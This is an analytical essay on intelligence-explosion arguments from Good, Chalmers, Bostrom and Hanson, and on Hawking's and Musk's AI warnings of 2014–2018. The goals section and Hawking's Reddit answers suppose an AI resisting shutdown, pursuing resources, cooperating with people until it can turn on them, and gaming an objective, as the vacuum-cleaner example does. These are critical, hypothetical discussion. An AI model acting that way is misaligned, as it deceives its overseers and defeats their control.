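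Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue. The definition must be this narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

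Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, since its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. The simulation would behave much like a human and would therefore count as AI. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer program can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses those processes too, because the argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle holds that a perfect simulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

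His second argument for the premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman pointed out that human existence is poor evidence that the task is easy, because intelligent observers always find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it succeeds on only one planet in a trillion. For this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper.

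The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Ordinary programming and machine learning look extendible, because programmers nearly always find ways to improve a first version. Brain emulation does not, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. So although emulation best supports the first premise, it provides little support for the second. Chalmers suggests that emulated brains, running fast or in large groups, would help people find an extendible method. This problem matters less today, because AI companies build language models by machine learning and have repeatedly made them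 more capable with more data, larger networks and better algorithms.

Chalmers supports the third premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for a whole series by showing that each member leads to the next. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some minimum margin, and every such machine can build a successor that beats it by at least the same margin, the series eventually reaches superintelligence.

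### The proportionality thesis

The step from each machine to its successor relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker can design a machine 10% more intelligent than any machine its maker could have designed. The table starts from a human level of 1 and shows the level machines reach after a given number of generations.

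| Gain in successive generations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 107 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, machines pass that threshold in the 49th generation, so the thesis has to hold for only about 50 generations. If each gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off about 21% above the human level. In the middle row, the gains shrink more slowly and intelligence has no ceiling, but reaching 100 times the human level would take about 60 billion billion generations.

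The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must be more intelligent than its maker by a fixed margin. This keeps the argument valid, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the claim that each machine can build such a successor.

The thesis also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose humans score 100 and a later machine scores 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, which counts powers of ten, the same scores are 2 and 4, so a hundredfold rise becomes a doubling. Chalmers restricts the argument to scales that fit people's ordinary judgments of intelligence, but those judgments come from comparing humans and animals and give little guidance about machines far more intelligent than either.

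His main evidence for the thesis is that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. He suggests that the gap in design ability between the mathematician Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing important. The example shows that some people cross a threshold others do not reach, but it doesn't show that a mind slightly better than Turing's would cross another one. Turing also had years of training and the work of earlier mathematicians to build on.

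Chalmers has a fallback argument based on speed if the thesis fails. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would be far beyond people even if none of its thoughts were cleverer than theirs. This is plausible, but it gives up part of the original conclusion, since Chalmers does not count speed alone as greater intelligence.

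A teacher in one of his audiences, at Berkeley, offered a useful parody of Good's argument. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. Good's argument has the same form, so its form alone cannot make its conclusion credible. A proponent has to show that designing AI differs from teaching. One difference is that AI designers can change the brain as well as the lessons.

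Chalmers counted about 15 of the 26 commentaries as favouring the idea of a singularity or discussing it sympathetically, and about ten as sceptical. He was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later criticised both Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

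### Obstacles and defeaters

At a discussion of the 2010 paper, the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not explode, according to *The Singularity, Again*. Chalmers had anticipated this objection with a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires only one ability that amplifies itself. Programming would be such an ability if better programmers can create systems that are better still at programming. Other abilities would then improve to the extent that they depend on programming or that good programmers can build systems that have them. Chalmers thought this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. Evidence of rapid improvement in programming would therefore support an explosion in programming, but each further ability would need its own evidence.

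He divided defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money. He expected the available energy to last for many generations of machines, although most feedback loops in nature run out of resources.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to build the next system. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Vinge had made a similar argument about competition. But the machines could also stop, either because people had designed them to or because they judged that more intelligent successors would not be in their interests. Chalmers allowed that a single AI+ that greatly valued building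 its successors might make the process inevitable, but only if it came first, since otherwise other machines could restrain it.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's formula in *Superintelligence* is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, notes in *Superintelligence 6* that the equation is true by definition. It predicts nothing without assumptions about how optimization power and recalcitrance change as the system improves.

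In the table below, a system starts at an intelligence level of 1 and at first gains 0.1 a year. "Rises" means increases in direct proportion to the system's intelligence, and "falls" means decreases in inverse proportion to it.

| Effort | Resistance | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Rises | Constant | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
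| Rises | Rises | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Rises | Falls | 2.0 | 10 | Infinite |

If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. It would also grow exponentially if Chalmers's proportionality thesis held and each generation took the same amount of time. If resistance rises as fast as intelligence, a self-improving system improves no faster than one improved from outside by a team of fixed size. An explosion to infinity requires resistance to fall, or effort to rise faster than intelligence.

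One of Bostrom's example equations reaches infinity after 18 months. He called his equations "intended for illustration only" and expected improvement to get harder near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner, according to *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He defined a takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, as fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He forecast that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

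He expected effort to increase in two stages. First, a machine near human level would attract investors and researchers. Later it would reach the "crossover", the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself. Grace illustrates how far an organisation can be from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its labour. Better products do help the company's employees improve those products further, but the effect is almost zero until the products do most of the employees' work.

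### Resistance near the human level

Many ways of raising intelligence bring smaller gains the further they are pursued. Better nutrition and public health help a lot at first and then very little, and enormous efforts to improve organisations make the world only a few percent more productive each year. Bostrom thought AI might be different near the human level for three reasons. Researchers might have everything ready except one key insight, and finding it would bring a large improvement at once. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the contents of the internet. Its owners could also make it many times larger simply by buying more computers.

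Grace doubted all three. She argued that a single missing insight could hold back any project, but that this rarely happens on a large scale and has no special connection with intelligence. A project could gain from the internet and extra hardware only once, she added, and developers would probably have done so before reaching human level. Later events support her on this point. AI companies trained language models on huge amounts of internet text, using very large numbers of chips, while the models were still well below human level at most tasks.

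She also looked for evidence that more effort speeds up a technology, and chose renewable energy as her example before she knew what the figures would show. Government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found showed surprisingly little relation to it. One example is not conclusive, and having AI researchers who work faster is different from giving researchers more money. Still, the result counts against assuming that progress increases in proportion to effort.

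In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions another reason for expecting quick progress. Bostrom argued that a machine would quickly cross the gap in intelligence between an unintelligent person and Einstein, because that gap is tiny compared with the one between a mouse and a human. Davis accepts the comparison but argues that even a small gap may take a long time to cross if nobody knows how, and that scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people share.

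### Goals and resources

A rapid rise in intelligence need not harm anyone, so Bostrom's warning also depends on two claims about goals. He had set these out two years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The first, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that a being could have this skill without grasping moral truths. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls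 on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

The reply succeeds largely because of the narrow definition of intelligence, and the thesis it defends is only about what is possible. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) points to the words "could be" in Bostrom's case for the thesis. To justify a warning, Bostrom must also show that harmful goals are reasonably likely. His only support for this is his judgment that a simple goal, such as calculating pi, is probably easier to build into a machine than human values are.

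The other claim, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. An agent can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips might use more and more resources to check that it had made exactly 32, if checking didn't set back any of its goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more with more computers, and fewer if people switched it off. It could cooperate with people for years and then turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more digits without them.

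Instrumental convergence also bears on Chalmers's motivational defeaters. If almost any goal gives a machine reason to improve its own thinking, machines will be less inclined to stop the process. But a machine also has reason to protect its goals, so it might refuse to build a successor it could not trust to share them.

Davis replied that greater intelligence need not bring greater power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked whether a superintelligence might relate to people as an elephant does to a mouse. He added that greater speed only saves time. MIRI responded that saving time is the advantage, since scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

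How much that thinking would achieve depends on the subject. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that research would soon have to wait for slower processes, such as experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates this with agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Greater intelligence helps an agent choose what to test but doesn't shorten the test. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, but needed 902 when each test took 100. Faster thinking would therefore help a machine much more with mathematics or software than with drugs or factories. Much of Bostrom's argument still holds, because AI research is mostly software work, although training and testing a new model also takes time.

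Davis objected most to Bostrom's view that teaching a machine ethics would be especially hard. He thought it would be fairly easy, because a machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand their morality. Its makers could then tell it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI replies that a machine could understand a moral rule without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Davis's proposal would work only if engineers could already make a machine reliably obey such an instruction.

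### Hanson's reply: growth across many firms

Bostrom's greatest fear was that a single project would get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the idea with Yudkowsky since 2008, thought this very unlikely. He accepted that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly all mental tasks and that the whole economy might then grow much faster. But he expected the change to be gradual and decentralised, without the sudden "foom" that would give one project a decisive lead (Econlib, 2013).

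Hanson regards intelligence as an average over many abilities, each of which relies on its own set of well-made parts, so no single improvement would raise them all. A team that improves one part usually sells the result, which earns money for its next project and lets others build on its work, and it would lose that income by keeping the invention secret. If better software makes it easier to write software, every competitor benefits. Hanson compares the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging all of modern industry in his workshop, when industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

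An intelligence explosion could happen without concentrating power. Suppose one project has 1% of the world's AI capacity, and every project doubles its capacity each month. After a year, the total is 4,096 times as large, and that project still has 1% of it.

Bostrom thought an explosion would favour the leading project, but whether it does depends on the type of growth. Suppose two projects share nothing and one starts 10% ahead. If both grow exponentially at the same percentage rate, the leader stays 10% ahead. If both follow the bottom row of the table for Bostrom's formula, the leader reaches infinity after about nine years, when its rival is only at level 11. A single winner is therefore likely if growth is faster than exponential and the leader can keep its methods secret.

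Hanson restated his case in 2023 in *What are reasonable AI fears*, where he argues that very sudden technical advances are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful methods that one project keeps secret for long. A reader answered that the first two tend to occur together, because a machine able to improve itself would produce both. If each of the three had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together once in 1,000 cases, but if the first two always came together, the figure would be once in 100.

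The AI industry of the 2020s fits part of Hanson's picture. Several companies have built systems of similar ability, and methods have spread quickly between them. The evidence fits less well with his view that abilities must improve one at a time, since training larger models on more text improved translation, programming and mathematics together.

If Hanson is right, Bostrom's claim about resources also becomes weaker. Bostrom acknowledged that rivals of similar power complicate the reasons for expanding without limit, in ways nobody fully understood. But many competing machines could still push people aside. Hanson proposed handling this the way societies pass power between generations, with contracts in which the old pay the young to remain loyal. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer such machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law, and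 pointed to what happened when powerful invaders met indigenous societies.

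## 2014 to 2018: what Hawking and Musk warned of

Hawking's best-known statements on AI began in May 2014 and ended with a book published a few months after his death in March 2018. Musk began warning about AI in the summer of 2014. Both took most of the argument from earlier writers, and each used only parts of it.

### Hawking's article with three colleagues

In May 2014 Hawking signed an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, prompted the article. The four men warned readers not to dismiss such machines as science fiction. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain. Superhuman machines could improve their own design repeatedly, as Good had realised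 in 1965, and trigger what Vinge called a singularity. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop "weapons we cannot even understand". The article said that the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could control it.

Physics supports the claim about particles, but that claim establishes only that a better thinking machine is possible. Chalmers's first premise, that people will build one before long, needs further support. The authors cited Good on self-improvement and wrote that an explosive transition was "possible", but did not discuss whether each redesign would keep yielding as much improvement as the last. Their remark about weapons applies the unpredictability claim to the things machines produce. A weapon whose workings people could not follow would be especially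 dangerous because they could hardly prepare a defence against it, but the authors gave no example of one.

They also compared AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would simply reply with a promise to leave the lights on. The comparison is a good argument for preparing if AI is certain to arrive and to be superior, but sceptics doubt both.

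The authors complained that almost nobody outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the risks, and named four of them. Moss (2014) notes that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The newspaper did not mention this in its notes on the authors. It also put Hawking's name in the headline, although the mathematician Olle Häggström guessed in a Swedish blog post that Tegmark had initiated and written the article, because it was so similar in content and style to an earlier text of Tegmark's (Haggstrom, 2014).

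### Slow evolution and fast machines

Hawking made his most famous remark on AI, about the end of the human race, in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about his new speech system, which used a simple form of AI to suggest his next word. He said that full AI would take off by itself and "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and "would be superseded". In May he and his colleagues had said only that an explosion was possible, and he offered no new evidence for the stronger claim.

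His argument compares generation times. A human generation lasts about 25 years. In that time, machines that took six months to design their successors would go through 50 rounds, enough to reach superintelligence if every round brought the same 10% gain. If the gains shrank quickly, the machines could level off at not much more than human intelligence, however fast the rounds came. Slow evolution therefore explains why people might not catch up with an intelligence explosion, but it gives no reason to expect one.

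Biological evolution is an odd measure of how fast people can adapt. Human abilities have grown enormously since the invention of writing, mostly through tools, schools and institutions, with little help from genetic change. Hawking himself did not think people would stay bound to natural selection. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (de Haldevang, 2018) reports that he expected some people to use gene editing to improve their memory, resistance to disease and length of life. These "superhumans" would keep improving themselves ever faster, and unimproved humans would die out or become unimportant. If he was right, some people could compete with the machines for longer than his BBC answer implies, though most would be no better off.

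### Competence, not malice

Hawking gave his most careful account of the danger in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers. A teacher of AI complained that journalists presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that they often misrepresented the matter and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He argued that a superintelligent machine would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own. He compared people to ants whose nest engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, even though the engineers do not hate ants.

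These are Bostrom's two claims about goals, in brief. A biologist objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, and that a designed machine need not. Hawking accepted the point about design but, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, answered that a very intelligent machine would probably seek survival and resources anyway, as means to whatever goal it had. The anthill example shows how indifference could be as deadly as hatred. It also assumes that machines would have as much power over people as engineers have over ants, which Davis disputed in his reply to Bostrom.

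Another questioner asked how a creature could become more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that humans had evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. These examples refute the idea that it can never happen, but neither involves a creator who designed something more intelligent, and Chalmers had used having children as his example of a method that people cannot easily extend. The threshold that mattered to Hawking was the point at which AI becomes better than people at designing AI. Beyond it "we may face an intelligence explosion", he wrote, and machines might end up further above people in intelligence than people are above snails. That gap is even larger than the one between mouse and human in Chalmers's definition of superintelligence.

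Hawking declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive. AI researchers had no consensus, and he advised readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether it would happen in their lifetime. He wanted research on making AI beneficial to start at once because it might take decades. He also had a concern that did not depend on superintelligence. If machines produced everything people needed, he expected either general luxury or mass poverty, depending on how the machines' owners shared the wealth.

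### The Cambridge speech and the last book

In October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre. The transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* does not mention an intelligence explosion. He argued that there was "no deep difference" between what brains and computers can achieve, so computers could in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. He warned that AI might bring autonomous weapons, economic disruption and new ways for the few to oppress the many, and that it might develop a will of its own that conflicted with ours. He did not explain where such a will would come from. In his Reddit account, it could be just a badly chosen goal pursued very well. Margaret Boden, a veteran AI researcher who spoke at the same event, worried about almost the opposite,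 that people would rely uncritically on systems with serious limitations.

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, Hawking (2018) tried to give the comparison between brains and computers a firmer basis. He saw no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he thought evolution implies that no qualitative difference separates an earthworm's brain from a human one. He concluded that computers could emulate human intelligence or exceed it. The step from earthworm to human is the weak point, because many small evolutionary steps can add up to a difference in kind, as they did between a patch of light-sensitive cells and an eye.

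Of these statements, the chapter also comes closest to giving a date. If computers kept doubling their speed and memory every 18 months, Hawking wrote, they would probably overtake people in intelligence "at some point in the next hundred years". A century of such doublings would multiply computing power by about 100 billion billion. The most pessimistic guess at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described was that computers fell ten billion times short of the brain, a gap that doubling at this rate would close in about 50 years. The forecast therefore allows for a large error about the brain's computing power, but it is much more likely to fail if the doubling stops, or if fast hardware is not enough without the right software, which was Allen's objection to Kurzweil.

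Much of the rest of the chapter is older text. It repeats, almost word for word, the passages about particles, aliens and ants, the warning from the BBC interview and whole sentences from a 2015 open letter on AI research. For the opposing view, Hawking reports that "others believe" people can command the technology "for a decently long time", which is very close to what Rollo Carpenter told the BBC in 2014. The chapter closes with a reader's question about whether people can always pull the plug. Hawking answered with a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies "There is now" and fuses its plug. He had given a better answer on Reddit, where he pointed out that a machine has reason to keep running because it must do so to achieve any other goal.

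### Musk, from the demon to the hedge fund

Musk traces his concern about AI to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whom he met at a conference in 2012, according to Readly's *The control key* (2023). Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness in the event of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats.

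In early August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also quotes a second post, in which Musk hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. Musk called this outcome "increasingly probable" but did not say why. His comparison with nuclear weapons conveys how much harm he feared but does not explain how it would happen. A bomb has no goals, and governments can control the uranium and plutonium it needs more easily than the copying of software.

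Musk's remarks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October 2014 were unprepared. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* reports that an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. He replied that people should be very careful, and that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, described this as a call for an international regulatory framework, which is rather firmer than what Musk said. Musk compared AI to the demon in stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control what he has summoned, and cannot. According to Live Science, he added that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, would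 be like a puppy beside the AI he had in mind. The demon comparison expresses a fair worry about overconfidence but assumes that control would fail.

By then Musk had joined the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that wanted to build an artificial brain. He said he wanted to keep an eye on what was happening in AI.

Two years later, in a documentary by Werner Herzog, Musk said the biggest risk was an AI that follows the will of whoever sets its goal, rather than one with a will of its own (Fortune, 2016). In his example, a hedge fund tells its AI only to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI could do so by betting against consumer companies, buying shares in arms makers and starting a war. This is close to Hawking's argument from competence. The scenario does not require an intelligence explosion, only a machine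 with enough skill and access to start the war.

In July 2017 Musk argued for regulating AI at a meeting of the National Governors Association in the United States. Governments usually regulate a technology after accidents and a public outcry. Musk told the governors that this would be too late for AI, because car crashes and faulty drugs harm some people, whereas AI threatened civilisation as a whole. His reasoning depends on whether regulators could learn from smaller accidents before any disaster. Hanson's gradual picture of progress suggests they could, but if machines improve very suddenly, the first serious failure is more likely to be the one that ends civilisation.

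### The 2015 open letter

Between the MIT remarks and the governors' meeting, Musk paid for research and helped found a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with Hawking and Musk on its scientific advisory board, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, lists Musk among those who attended. By 11 January more than 70 researchers had signed an open letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter eventually received more than 11,000 signatures.

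The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is much milder than either man's own warnings. The signatories asked for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or a singularity, and did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. This helps explain why people who disagreed about the larger danger could all sign. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did, and so did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has long been sceptical of such fears.

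A longer document attached to the letter set out what the research might be. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted.
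- Security means protecting a system from deliberate manipulation.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can clean up the most dirt by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The instruction should have been to keep the floor clean.

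For the longer term, they proposed work on machines that would not resist being switched off or given a new purpose, and on how to verify a system that rewrites itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem complicates such verification. It shows that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor with equally powerful reasoning will reason soundly. Good's chain of machines would meet this problem at every step if each machine had to prove its successor sound.

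On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason, which was that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and he agreed with them. According to CSER (2015), researchers anywhere in the world could apply, and most of the money was for technical work, with the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. Fortune (2015) reported that by July, 37 research groups had received a total of about $7 million from Musk's gift and the Open Philanthropy Project. This was a real change from 14 months earlier, when the article of May 2014 complained that hardly any such research existed.

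### Why Musk helped to found OpenAI

On 11 December 2015, researchers and investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its funders had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. The founders thought AI might in the extreme case match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that how much damage it could do was as hard to imagine as how much benefit it could bring. They promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage researchers to publish their work. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which copied the announcement that day, says they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

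Musk's reasons began with a dinner discussion in which he and Altman decided that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by large corporations. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes a biography of Musk for this account, along with Musk's remark that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Altman expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad one, just as most people together contain a "Dr. Evil", according to Elektor Magazine. Musk was also thinking of a particular rival. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether any technology company worried him, he said, "I won't name a name, but there is only one" (SiliconANGLE). Judging by his later messages to OpenAI's leaders, he probably meant Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014.

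This plan fits Hanson's picture of the future much better than Bostrom's. Many systems can check one another only while their abilities stay roughly equal. If growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead can become overwhelming. Publishing the methods removes only part of that lead, because the project with the most computers can still run them fastest. The plan also assumes that the owners of most AI systems can control them. If nobody knows how to do that, giving everyone a system creates more systems that nobody can control. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Musk's wish for regulation, since a regulator can inspect a handful of companies more easily than everyone who has downloaded the code.

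In an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Musk acknowledged that wide distribution of AI was not a full solution but called it the best alternative he could think of. His more immediate fear was that a dictator or an intelligence agency might steal a powerful AI from its makers. To address the problem of control, he proposed a fast connection between the brain and computers, so that people would merge with AI and not have to fear it, "because we are the AI, collectively". He compared the result to the cortex and the older limbic system, which work together well enough that nobody wants to lose either. Vinge had considered a similar path in 1993 and doubted that it was safe.

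Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. In 2024, during a legal dispute with him, OpenAI wrote that he had rated its chance of success at zero and planned to build a competing AGI at Tesla. In December 2018 he told its leaders by email that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". By OpenAI's account, Musk was planning to build AGI himself within three and a half years of comparing AI to a summoned demon. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because a person who fears AGI but expects someone to build it anyway may prefer to be the builder. But everyone racing to build AGI can reason in the same way, which makes the race go faster.

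### What their authority can support

The table shows how each statement dealt with the main steps from the possibility of superhuman machines to the danger.

| Statement | Machines can surpass people | They improve themselves at a rising pace | They harm people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues, May 2014 | Argument from physics | Possibility, citing Good | Open question about control |
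| Musk's posts, August 2014 | "Increasingly probable" | No mention | Comparison with nuclear weapons |
| Musk at MIT, October 2014 | Assumption | No mention | Image of the demon |
| Hawking to the BBC, December 2014 | Assumption | Assertion | Argument from slow evolution |
| Hawking on Reddit, October 2015 | Argument from evolution | Possibility | Argument from goals and resources |
| Musk in Herzog's film, 2016 | No mention | No mention | Argument from a badly set goal |
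| Hawking in Cambridge, October 2016 | Argument from brains and computers | No mention | Assertion about a conflicting will |
| Hawking's last book, 2018 | Earthworms and Moore's law | Possibility | Same argument as on Reddit |

Neither man gave evidence that AI could keep improving itself, as an intelligence explosion requires. Hawking asserted it several times, on Good's authority or his own, while Musk hardly relied on it in these years. Musk feared that people would lose control of a powerful machine or that the wrong people would gain control of it, and either could happen without an intelligence explosion.

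Hawking's knowledge of physics bears on whether matter can be arranged to think better than a brain does. It does not settle that question, because Roger Penrose, who had proved theorems about spacetime singularities with him, believed that no computer program could reproduce human thought. Knowledge of physics is little help in judging whether better AI designers would find the next improvement easier or harder. On that question, Russell's signature on the 2014 article counted for more than Hawking's, since Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Hawking also reused so much wording that his five statements are not five separate judgments. The science writer Michael Brooks, reviewing Hawking's last book, found its remarks on AI "curiously prosaic". Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) quotes that phrase and asks whether fame had stood in for knowledge.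 The remarks may still be true even if they are unoriginal, but the support for them then comes from the people who first made the argument.

Musk invested in AI companies, talked with their founders and knew how engineers respond to competition, so his view that rivals would press ahead deserves some weight. His predictions about timing deserve less, because he was wrong even about rockets, which he understood far better than AI. In the 2016 interview he thought a meaningful number of people might go to Mars in about ten years, "maybe sooner", and ten years later nobody had gone.

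Specialists have a poor record too. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark recall that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and they use the example against anyone who is certain that human-level AI will not come. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 1978 is an equally fair example against confidence that it will. The AI specialists who had examined the intelligence explosion most formally by then were on a 2008–2009 panel of the field's main American association. They reported "overall skepticism" about it but still wanted more research on how complex systems behave.

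That research can be justified without an accurate estimate of the risk. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compare it to home insurance: a household with a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house has reason to pay about $300 a year for cover. Similarly, a small but real chance of losing control of AI would justify a few million dollars in grants. A law that delayed useful systems for years would cost far more, so its supporters would need a better estimate of the danger than Hawking or Musk supplied.

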